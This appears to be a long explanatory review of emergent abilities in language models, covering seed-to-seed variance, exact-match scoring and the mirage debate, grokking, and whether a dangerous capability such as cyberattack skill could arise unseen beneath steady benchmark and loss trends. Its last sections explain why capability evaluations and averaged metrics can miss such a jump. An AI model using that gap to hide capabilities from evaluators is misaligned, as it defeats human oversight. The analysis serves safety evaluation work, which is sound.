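Training hundreds of larger language models from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with trained models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the weights in a model's last attention layer and output layer with random ones, then continued to train the whole network. They trained 80 such copies in most settings, but 20 in the tests that varied the larger model's training data. The training text mixed news pages with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question.

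| Parameters | Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Near 0% for most copies |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | Near 0% for one cluster, 25% or more for the other |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20% | About 25% or more for all copies |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | About 25% or more for all copies |

Guessing would give 25%, so a copy that scored near zero was failing to produce a valid option. Much of the gap between the clusters therefore comes from whether a copy answered in the right format. Only the copies that scored well above 25% had recovered some of the original model's knowledge.

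The losses on MMLU answers were also clustered, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The training losses of 80 copies, by contrast, formed one smooth, nearly symmetrical peak, with no sign of two groups.

These copies are an imperfect stand-in for separately pretrained models. They all inherited the same lower layers, so they had already learned the same things about language and the world, which could make them more alike than independent models would be. Randomizing layers and then retraining briefly could have the opposite effect, splitting the copies in a way that ordinary training would not. The experiment shows that chance can divide language models into clusters on a familiar benchmark, but not how often this happens in normal pretraining.

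### Abilities that arrive at different steps

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the checkpoints of the fifty Pythia runs to find when abilities appeared. They tested four tasks: finishing a sequence that had already appeared once, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They counted a run as having an ability if its final checkpoint gave the correct next token the highest probability. They then found when the ability appeared by binary search over the run's checkpoints, which takes about eight tests instead of 154.

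All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to finish the repeated sequence. At smaller sizes, some runs never did. Runs of the same size learned it at widely different steps, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the run that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then shot up between two consecutive checkpoints.

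The spacing of the checkpoints limits how sudden we can say a change was. After the first thousand steps, the Pythia runs have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A change between two neighbouring checkpoints could have taken 10 steps or nearly 1,000. At step 100,000, that is at most 1% of the training so far, which is abrupt in relative terms, but at step 2,000 it could be half.

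Each task also consisted of a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues chose this design because different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, even within one run. Only seven of the ten largest models could copy correctly on every prompt tested. The date for "copying" is therefore the date for copying one sequence, and a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually. The researchers also assumed, when searching for that date, that a model keeps the ability once it has gained it. They say they checked this, but in other models the loss on a single token often rises again after falling.

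### Copying attention from a later checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the models. An attention head computes a table of weights, S, that determines how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the information, V, that each earlier token passes on. The head's output is the product SV. The researchers ran the same prompt through the checkpoints just before and just after an ability appeared. Using a technique called patching, they replaced a head's S in the earlier model with the later model's table, S′, and left everything else unchanged, so that the head produced S′V.

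They patched each head separately, ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, and then patched the top 16 together. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, though no single head was enough. For the repeated sequence, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, much like the pair of heads behind induction.

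The result is good evidence that the earlier model could already use the right information once its attention was directed to the right place. This is less surprising for copying than for other tasks, since a table that points to the token to be copied contains most of the answer. The ranking and the final test also used the same prompt, which favours heads that happen to help on that prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues compared the top heads across different copying prompts, the overlap averaged almost five times the level expected by chance, but in one run it was hardly above that level.

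Artificial tasks gave cleaner evidence. In one, a one-layer transformer learned 16 parity problems at once, each with one output bit that depended on three input bits. The loss fell in a series of sharp drops. Baherwani and colleagues examined one drop and found that two heads had just learned to attend to the right inputs for one output bit. When they nudged every head towards the correct inputs from the start, the network learned almost at once and without plateaus. With eight relevant inputs per output, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help, but finished learning in under 1,000 with it.

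More heads also sped up learning. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches independently for a useful pattern, so adding heads makes it more likely that one finds it. In the simplest model of sudden learning, the chance of success is the same at every step, which would make learning times vary widely between runs. With an average of 40,000 steps, the earliest of ten runs would typically learn at around step 4,000 and the latest at around step 117,000. Ten seeds per size are too few to test this prediction properly.

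### Stages that recur across seeds

Other experiments suggest that training is much more regular. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on algebra problems in which each letter's meaning changed from one sequence to the next, so the models had to work out the rules from the examples in each sequence. The models first learned where the punctuation goes, and then which letters belong together. Next they learned to copy an answer already given, including reusing the answer for "ab" when asked for "ba". They then learned to recognise the element that leaves others unchanged and to rule out impossible answers. Last, they partly learned to chain several facts together. These stages occurred in the same order across seeds and settings. Copying appeared abruptly, while the later skills improved more gradually.

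Wang and colleagues found similar timing across seeds, which points the same way, although they showed only representative tokens. They measured the order of learning more fully on their arithmetic task, using two runs trained on different mixtures of easy and hard problems. For each test problem, they counted how many others the model had learned before it in each run. The counts from the two runs had a correlation of 0.87, but agreed less closely for problems learned late. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also reports that skills emerged in a consistent order, but at different times, across nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Because these were different models and not repeated runs, their agreement suggests that the order depends on more than the details of one design.

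Skills can arrive in a consistent order even when their timing is random. Suppose one skill arrives at step 2,000, give or take 500, and another at step 50,000, give or take 10,000. Every run will learn them in the same order, but the later skill's arrival will vary by tens of thousands of steps. The order should differ between runs only among skills of similar difficulty. The 16 output bits in the artificial task were equally hard, and different seeds learned them in different orders. The algebra skills differ in difficulty, and some probably build on others.

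Results also look more regular when researchers measure something broad. Van der Wal and colleagues divided the Pythia runs into phases using general statistics of the weights, such as their overall size. At 160 million parameters, the phases changed at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, and the spread across seeds was never more than 1,600 steps. These runs are among those in which single prompts became solvable at scattered times. Every run followed the same schedule for the size of updates, regardless of what it had learned, which may explain some of the regular timing of the phases. The timing was less regular at 410 million parameters. Even excluding two runs that had gone wrong, the first change came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of more than 22,000 steps.

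These results most likely differ because training fixes the rough order of learning and the timing of common, easy skills, while chance has more influence on skills that appear late or that the model can barely learn. Nobody has tested this directly by measuring when many skills of known difficulty appear across a large number of seeds.

### Equal loss and different answers

Two runs can also reach the same loss but answer questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia runs of the same size had similar benchmark scores but only moderate agreement on individual questions, with a kappa of about 0.5. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option 62.5% of the time.

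Differences much smaller than a new seed can have this effect. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took a checkpoint of a model with 77 million parameters, changed its weights by a nominal 0.00001 and continued training both versions on the same text in the same order. When they did this at step 2,000, the two versions predicted a different next token in 35.7% of cases after 200 more steps, and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. The loss was nearly unchanged. On one benchmark with two options per question, 28 of 200 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56%, so 14 correct answers became wrong and 14 wrong ones became correct. The same change at step 4,000 altered none of those 200 answers.

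Most of the changed predictions were near-ties. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.251 and another 0.249, a tiny change reverses their order and barely affects the loss. A model that scores 56% where guessing scores 50% is also close to guessing on most questions. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, only 2.3% of preferred tokens differed. Generated text diverged more, because one different word changes the context for everything after it, and about a third of OLMo's outputs differed. Switching between nearly equal options does not change what a model can do, however. The models compared were also copies of a single run that differed by one small change, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far independent seeds would differ.

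The grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues is a stronger case. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Every training example of this fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the main one. Only the second rule is correct in English. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The models only copied statements like this one in training, and did not have to turn them into questions until the test.

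With three layers, most of 80 runs scored around 70% on the test and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. Both groups of six-layer runs could answer questions like those in training almost perfectly, but they applied different rules to the new ones. Each run was more consistent with the larger model, but which rule it applied still depended partly on the seed.

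### What one frontier run can reveal

Few developers can afford to train a frontier model ten times, and even much smaller studies often use one run per setting. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that, across three seeds, the average over many benchmarks varied by only 0.5 percentage points, while the score on a grammar test varied by 1.6. The new training method appeared to raise or lower the grammar score depending on the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten models with 7 billion parameters each, but the models' creators have not released the checkpoints.

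A single training run shows what that model can do, and its checkpoints can show when an ability appeared and how long the change took. But one run shows very little about how likely the model was to learn the ability. By the usual statistical standard, one success is consistent with any chance of success above 5%, and one failure with any chance below 95%. If a developer's new, larger model has an ability that the previous one lacked, both sizes might still have had a 50% chance of learning it. In that case, this result would occur a quarter of the time.

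Larger models acquired the simple abilities in these experiments more reliably, so a frontier model would probably learn most of what smaller models can do regardless of its random seed. The outcome should be least certain for abilities that models have only just become large enough to learn, which in a frontier model are the new ones. No experiment described here repeated training at frontier scale, so this is an extrapolation from small models.

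Researchers also can't easily tell from one run whether it is unusual. Two of the ten Pythia runs at 410 million parameters had loss spikes and finished with clearly worse scores. Their weight statistics differed from those of the other eight long before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues could recognise this only because they had the other eight for comparison. Even then, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

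Developers could get part of the benefit of repeated runs by restarting one run several times from a late checkpoint, with the remaining text in a different order each time. Like the Qwen copies, the branches would share everything learned up to that point. Comparing them could show how much chance affects the skills acquired after the checkpoint, but not whether another run would have acquired the earlier ones.

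## How scores and thresholds make gradual change look sudden

Averaging can turn many sudden changes into a smooth curve, but a scoring rule can also make a smooth change look like a jump. This second effect is central to a dispute about emergent abilities. The dispute began with graphs of benchmark scores against model size.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered dozens of examples from earlier studies in which scores stay close to the level of guessing as models grow, then rise well above it. GPT-3 solved almost no short arithmetic problems until it had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA solved almost none until it had 68 billion. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training was the cause. Google's PaLM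 later beat chance on the test with 540 billion parameters and a broadly similar design, so size may have been the main obstacle. Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, by whether scores rose suddenly with model size, and found no clear pattern in the kinds of task where they did.

### The arithmetic of exact-match scoring

Many benchmarks use exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

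| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Expected wrong tokens out of 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of getting the whole answer right | 0.0001% | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% removes six of the ten expected errors but leaves the exact-match score near zero. A further rise to 99% removes fewer than four more errors but increases the score by 81 percentage points. A short test exaggerates the flat start. At 70% per-token accuracy, the model would get about one answer in 1,250 completely right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test 92% of the time.

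Results for three-digit addition fit this pattern. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites exact-match scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If every answer were three tokens long, these scores would imply that the models got 22%, 43% and 93% of single tokens right. Accuracy per token would then rise by about 19 percentage points per doubling of model size in the first interval and 13 in the second, so its growth would slow even as the exact-match score jumped from 8% to 80%.

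### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to argue that many emergent abilities are products of the scoring rule. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters, N. If it falls as a power law with exponent a, a model gets an answer of L tokens right with probability

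exp(−L × (N/c)^(−a))

where c is a constant. They then rescored GPT-3's answers to two arithmetic tasks by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to make an answer correct. The answers were the same, but performance now improved steadily with model size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

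Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei had labelled emergent. Only four of 39 scoring rules produced an emergent ability, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. Some of LaMDA's jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

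They also created jumps on purpose, using networks that compress and reconstruct images. As the networks grew, their average error fell smoothly, but counting the images whose error was below a cut-off made the ability seem to appear suddenly. This proves that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself. The 92% figure is less decisive, because it would mean little if BIG-Bench scored most of its tasks by those two rules anyway. The GPT-3 test used only four models, the largest 26 times the size of the next, so it could not have shown what happened between those two sizes. Berti and colleagues add that the graph of exact-match accuracy measured on more test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

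The formula also explains less of the steepness than it seems to. A longer answer has the same effect as a larger c, which moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. Whatever the length of the answer, a model must grow by a factor of 22^(1/a) to go from 10% to 90%, which is 22 if a is 1 and about 480 if a is 0.5. To get from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition with only 13 times as many parameters, a would have to be about 0.9. So if the formula is right, the loss on these sums fell with model size far faster than the average loss of the Pythia models, whose exponent was 0.083. Exact-match scoring accounts for the flat start, but it doesn't explain why the models improved so quickly at arithmetic in particular.

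Part of the answer may be that models often output their most likely token instead of choosing at random according to their probabilities. The output then changes from wrong to right when the correct token becomes the most likely one, which can make the rise steeper than the formula predicts.

Multiple-choice grade works the same way. On a question with two options, a model scores 0 if it gives the right answer a probability of 0.49 and 1 if it gives it 0.51. But this threshold makes a benchmark's average jump only if many questions cross it at nearly the same model size. The average rises smoothly if they cross at widely different sizes. To explain a jump in multiple-choice accuracy, we therefore still need to explain why so many questions improved together.

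Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring explained their results. On six tasks, LaMDA's loss on the right answers fell at model sizes where its scores were still flat. This supports the mirage argument, but on the three tasks with written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at about the size where the scores began to rise sharply. Wei and colleagues also found three tasks on which scores that give partial credit jumped. One of these scores was BLEU, which compares runs of one to four words with a reference answer. If each word is right with probability p, BLEU is roughly p^2.5, so it also exaggerates late progress, though much less than exact match does over 20 tokens.

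Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than in the paper. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that only some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may have others that are truly emergent.

### Why the gain can still be real

Exact-match scoring can explain why a curve rises sharply, but the improvement is just as useful. If a computer command has 20 tokens and fails when any of them is wrong, a model that gets 80% of tokens right will produce a working command about once in 87 attempts. At 99%, about four in five commands will work. For somebody who needs working commands, the exact-match score is the right measure, and the model has become far more useful.

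Partial credit can hide how wrong an answer is. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) treats the dispute as partly about what a score shows about real mastery of a task. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best way to score a task may depend on what people want, and that people's judgements may have thresholds.

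How sudden the gain is in practice also depends on how people use the model. If they can check answers easily and try 100 times, a model that gets 80% of tokens right has a 69% chance of producing at least one working command. The model therefore becomes useful to them earlier than the exact-match score suggests. The smooth per-token accuracy curve is most helpful for forecasting, because it can show progress while the exact-match score is still close to zero.

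### Jumps that survive continuous scoring

If scoring rules created every jump, the jumps should all disappear under a continuous score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, using models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and compared its scores on 12 benchmarks with its average training loss. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of size.

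Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks, but on the other four they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. When Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with the probability that the model gave to the right option, the threshold remained.

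They also explain why a falling Brier score, where lower is better, can be misleading. Suppose a model knows nothing about four-option questions and always gives option A a probability of 1. It scores 0 on the quarter of questions it gets right and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 knows just as little but scores 0.75. Du and colleagues read Schaeffer's LaMDA graphs as showing that only the largest model did better than this kind of uninformed guess. They had to assume how Schaeffer had scaled the scores, so the point is plausible but not certain.

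Du and colleagues found that scores began to climb only once the loss fell below 2.2, and then climbed gradually. This is good evidence against steady improvement from the beginning, but not evidence that the ability arrived all at once. The models may have been learning how to answer multiple-choice questions as well as the subject matter. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the mathematics problems, which have no answer options, also showed a threshold, but Du and colleagues did not rescore those problems continuously. The 2.2 threshold also does not carry over to models with other training text or tokenizers.

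Berti and colleagues summarise two studies that differ on whether models change abruptly. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found abrupt changes in how much models learned from them as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose. The changes also appeared in the loss on held-out text. Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of public models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. But their curves combine models from many developers, with different designs and training text. If each family of models improved suddenly at a different size, the combined curve would still be smooth.

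The most controlled evidence comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who trained small transformers on an artificial task involving rows of coloured cells. A hidden rule set the colour of each cell from three neighbouring cells in the row above. With short rows, the training loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, it stayed on a plateau for longer and then dropped more abruptly, and with 512 cells per row the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers steered the network's attention towards the right cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every length they tested. They used the same loss function throughout, so longer rows made learning more abrupt because the right cells were harder to find, not because of the scoring rule.

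Continuous scores can also make gradual change look sudden. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and the log-odds of the right one rise steadily from −10 to +10 during training. The probability of the right token stays below 1% for the first quarter of the run, then climbs from 10% to 90% in about a fifth of it, but the loss on that token falls steadily from the start. Checking the loss as well as the probability would therefore show whether a sudden rise, like those Baherwani and colleagues found in the Pythia models, followed a long period of steady improvement.

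*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) may have a similar problem. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and report a transition from fragments to real words that did not appear in the loss. But a word is correct only if all its letters are, so counting correct words is a form of exact-match scoring. A steady rise in accuracy per letter could produce much of the transition.

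Continuous scoring therefore removes some jumps but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reaches the same conclusion. It cites sharp changes in continuous scores, in losses on single examples and in models' internal representations.

### What a smooth continuous average leaves open

When a jump disappears under continuous scoring, performance on parts of the task may still have changed suddenly. The rescored curve is an average over many questions, which can hide sudden changes on individual ones.

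Two models might each average four token errors per 20-token answer. One has an 80% chance of getting each token right on every question. The other gets every token right on 80% of the questions and every token wrong on the rest. Their average edit distances are identical, but the first has an exact-match score of about 1% and the second a score of 80%. If the second model kept learning one complete answer at a time, its average edit distance could fall as smoothly as the first model's, even though each answer went from entirely wrong to entirely right in a single step.

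Comparing the two kinds of score can help show whether errors are scattered across many answers or whether the model has mastered some questions and fails completely on others. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, which fits scattered errors better. This result does not show that individual tokens improved gradually, however. If a model always got 80% of the tokens right and always got the others wrong, with the failures scattered at random, its exact-match accuracy on 20-token answers would still be about 0.8^20. Each token it got right could have gone from failure to success in one step.

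The mirage argument is therefore a strong reason not to infer a sudden change in the model from a jump in its benchmark score. It provides little evidence about how suddenly a model learns any one part of a task.

### Gradual change before a sudden improvement

A threshold can also be in the model rather than in the scoring rule. The best-studied example is grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones, then suddenly succeeds on those too after much more training.

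Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a small transformer when its accuracy rises suddenly. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the model soon got all of those right. It did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. The loss on those pairs also dropped suddenly, so exact-match scoring did not cause the jump in accuracy.

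The network had learned to treat addition as rotation. Imagine a circle with 113 evenly spaced points. Turning by 100 points and then by another 50 takes you once around the circle and 37 points further, which is the right answer. The network represented each number by its position on five such circles, with a different step size on each. For every possible answer c, it added up five waves of the form

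cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the step size. All five waves peak at the right answer. If they had equal weight, their sum would be 5 there and about −2 at the numbers on either side.

Knowing this mechanism, Nanda and colleagues used two "progress measures" to track how far it had developed at any point in training. The restricted loss measures how well the network does when only the five waves are kept in its output. The excluded loss measures how well it does on its training examples when those waves are removed. If the network had merely memorised the examples, removing a few waves should do little harm.

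| Passes through the training data | Ordinary loss | Progress measures | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls on training pairs, stays high on new ones | Excluded loss falls too | The network memorises its examples |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat on both | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall | The rotation mechanism forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly on new pairs | Restricted loss keeps falling | The memorised solution fades |

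Weight decay, a part of the training method that keeps shrinking the weights, seems to drive this change. Rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does, so the network gradually shifts towards it. The rotation mechanism had been growing for 8,000 passes before performance on new pairs improved. The "sudden" phase lasted 4,600 passes, about a third of all training by the time it ended, so it was abrupt mainly compared with the long plateau before it.

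This is strong evidence of hidden progress because Nanda and colleagues understood the mechanism and confirmed it by removing parts of the network's computation. But both progress measures are averages over many pairs and all five waves, so they could hide smaller steps. The researchers also needed the finished network to know which waves to look for, and they could not predict when the improvement would come.

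*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, the 2022 study of parity by Barak and colleagues, introduced the idea of a progress measure. The loss stays flat at first, as if the network were searching at random for the right digits, but Barak and colleagues proved that training was steadily strengthening the relevant connections. In simplified terms, the useful signal is a product, as in the earlier network with two weights in a row. If the network used each of three digits at a strength of 0.1, the signal would be 0.001, rising to 0.125 at a strength of 0.5 and 0.73 at 0.9. The arithmetic is the same as for exact match over three tokens, but here the multiplication happens inside the network, so changing the scoring rule would not remove it. Harris's response threshold for rats has a similar effect.

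Later work has found similar delays in other tasks, including the binary and modular addition described earlier. Abramov and colleagues produced grokking in a 2025 experiment, described by Berti and colleagues, on questions that require combining several real-world facts. Du and colleagues suggest that their loss threshold may have a related cause, since a language model may already have fitted some patterns, such as addition, while it is still learning the rest of its training text. They did not test this, and most pretraining lacks the long period of perfect training accuracy that defines grokking.

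### Telling the cases apart

Whether a change was gradual depends on which parts of the model researchers track. In Nanda and colleagues' network, answers to new problems improved over a fairly short period, while the mechanism that produced them developed gradually. Researchers who claim that a model learned something suddenly therefore need to specify which parts they tracked as well as which score they used.

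*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks on an apparent jump, including a continuous score, separate results for easy and hard questions, different prompts, and internal measures that might change before the jump. The table adds the checks needed to detect steps that averaging hides. "Parts" here means single questions or tokens, followed through the training of one model.

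| Parts | Measured curve | Typical cause | Test that identifies the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Smooth | Each part improves slowly and the score credits partial progress | Plot the loss on each part at closely spaced checkpoints. Most of the changes span many checkpoints. |
| Gradual | Stepped | The score requires a complete answer or has a cut-off | Rescore the same answers by the loss on each part, and add test questions. The jump disappears and the parts improve slowly. |
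| Stepwise | Smooth | The parts change at different times | Plot each part separately. Most have a short transition, and the transition times are widely spread. |
| Stepwise | Stepped | Many parts change at about the same time | Rescore continuously and plot each part. The jump remains, and most parts change within the same short period. |

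## Whether a dangerous capability could appear beneath steady benchmark trends

If single skills arrive in steps beneath a smooth average, one of them might complete a dangerous capability: an ability to do severe harm or to help somebody else do it, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. Benchmark scores would keep rising steadily and loss would keep falling, with no visible sign of the change. The argument for this worry has four premises:

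1. Models learn some component skills suddenly.
2. Each of those skills counts for very little in the averages that people watch.
3. Some dangerous tasks stay out of reach until a model gains one last missing skill.
4. Nobody runs a test aimed at such a task in time.

Developers take the possibility seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

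### Sudden skills in small and large models

Nearly all the direct evidence for sudden learning comes from small models. The networks that learned parity or modular addition were tiny, the Pythia models that became able to solve individual prompts between two checkpoints had at most 410 million parameters, and the main model in the study of stepwise token learning had 1.5 billion. Evidence from larger models points more towards abilities starting late than appearing suddenly. On the four benchmarks with a loss threshold, the scores of models with up to 32 billion parameters rose gradually once their loss fell below the threshold.

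None of these experiments studied the reinforcement learning that now gives frontier models much of their ability. A skill could appear more abruptly at that stage, because training rewards whole solutions, or more gradually, because the model already has most of the component skills. The first premise is therefore well supported for narrow skills in small networks, but applying it to models that could do serious harm is an extrapolation.

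### How little one skill weighs

The second premise is mostly arithmetic, and it holds for models of any size. Suppose that 5 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions require a certain skill. A model that goes from failing all five to passing all five gains 0.5 percentage points. At 50% accuracy, the score's standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

so the largest possible gain is less than a third of the ordinary sampling error.

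Asking every checkpoint the same 1,000 questions removes the variation due to question choice, but answers also flip for trivial reasons. In one experiment, a tiny change to a small model's weights flipped 28 of 200 answers. At that rate, 140 of 1,000 answers would flip, and if they flipped in random directions, the score would typically move by about 1.2 points. Larger models seem to be more stable, so their noise may be closer to the size of the gain.

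The effect on loss is even smaller. If the loss on one token falls by 3 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), the model gives that token about 20 times as much probability, for example 80% instead of 4%. When this happens to one token in 100,000, the mean loss falls by 0.00003 nats. OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, so the trend alone produces a drop of that size in under two hours.

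The calculation assumes that the skill affects few tokens. Induction heads, by contrast, help predict so many tokens that their formation left a visible bump in the aggregate loss. Skills useful for cyberattacks may also affect more than one token in 100,000, since many are ordinary programming skills and OpenAI measures loss on its own code. The assumption is most likely to hold for knowledge that rarely appears in text, such as an unusual laboratory technique.

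### A reported change in truthfulness

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) reports that the trend in truthfulness, a trait relevant to safety, reverses as models grow, while the loss stays smooth. Amin compared 63 models from 16 families on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Amin found that in most families truthfulness falls as reasoning improves among the smaller models, but above some critical size both improve together. The loss of the eight Pythia models in the study follows a power law to within about 1% and shows no sign of this reversal.

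The main result is a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores across those eight Pythia models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that change steadily with model size, one up and one down, will correlate almost perfectly. The correlation also fits poorly with a change of direction at the critical size, which Amin puts at 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia. Two of the eight models are well above that size, and if truthfulness had clearly recovered in them, the correlation over all eight would be weaker. The 95% interval for the critical size runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, so its upper end is beyond the largest Pythia model, at 12 billion. The strong positive correlation comes from large models in other families.

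Those families contain few sizes. Falcon has three, so there are only two steps between sizes where a change of direction could appear. Amin also cites OLMo, from the research institute AI2, as independent confirmation. Between its 1-billion and 7-billion versions, the reasoning score rises by 13.9 points and the score on TruthfulQA, the truthfulness test, stays at 31.1%. Amin divides the change in truthfulness by the change in reasoning and treats any result between −0.1 and 0.1 as the transition. OLMo's result is exactly zero. But TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so the standard error at this score is about 1.6 points. A rise of that size would have given a result of 0.12, which is outside Amin's range.

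Amin also divides both scores by the width of the network, which makes the correlation positive in all five families tested. Amin interprets this as a sign that narrow networks cause the conflict, but acknowledges that dividing both scores by the same growing number can create a positive correlation by itself. For example, suppose width grows from 1 unit to 10 while reasoning rises from 30 to 70 and truthfulness falls from 40 to 32. After the division, reasoning falls from 30 to 7 and truthfulness from 40 to 3.2, so the two appear to move together.

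Amin says that the claim would be weakened if a family of at least five models between 0.1 and 10 billion parameters showed no change of direction. The five Qwen3 models show none, which Amin attributes to carefully chosen training data. The paper does support a more modest point, which earlier studies had also made, that truthfulness scores can fall and then recover as models grow, even though loss falls throughout. But anyone who tracked TruthfulQA would see this, so it is not a change that benchmarks conceal.

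### Tasks that wait for a last skill

The third premise concerns how skills combine. Suppose a task has ten steps, each needing a different skill. A model completes a step 95% of the time if it has learned the skill and 5% of the time if it has not. Its average score when the skills are tested separately is the mean of the ten success rates, but its chance of completing the whole task is their product.

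| Skills learned | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ten skill tests | 50% | 77% | 86% | 95% |
| Chance of completing the whole task | Below 0.0001% | 0.2% | 3% | 60% |

Each new skill adds nine points to the average, but the tenth also adds 57 points to the chance of completing the task. If the model learns the skills at regular intervals, the average climbs in a straight line, while the model almost always fails the task until it learns the last skill.

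Exact-match scoring involves the same multiplication, but changing the scoring rule can't remove the jump here, because a plan with one missing step really does fail. An average of 86% also doesn't show when the model will learn the last skill. If that skill is rare in the training text, the model might learn it much later than the others, and the timing might vary between runs with different random seeds.

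The jump in this example is as large as possible because the task has only one route to success and nobody else can supply the missing skill. If an attacker can do the tenth step without help, or can buy a tool that does it, the model becomes dangerous once it has the other nine skills. Attackers with different skills need different amounts of help from a model, so the danger grows gradually across a population of them.

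### Why attacks might improve gradually

Unlike in the ten-step example, cyberattackers can often retry a failed step or look for another way in. A partly successful attack may also do damage, for example if the intruder copies some files but never reaches the main database. There are also many possible targets, some much better defended than others, so the share that a model can break into may rise smoothly even if each target becomes vulnerable suddenly once the model has the right skills.

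The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* plots the average number of steps each model completes in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, so partial success counts. To see how much counting partial success matters, assume as a simplification that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attack ends at the first step the model cannot complete.

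| Chance of success at each try | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
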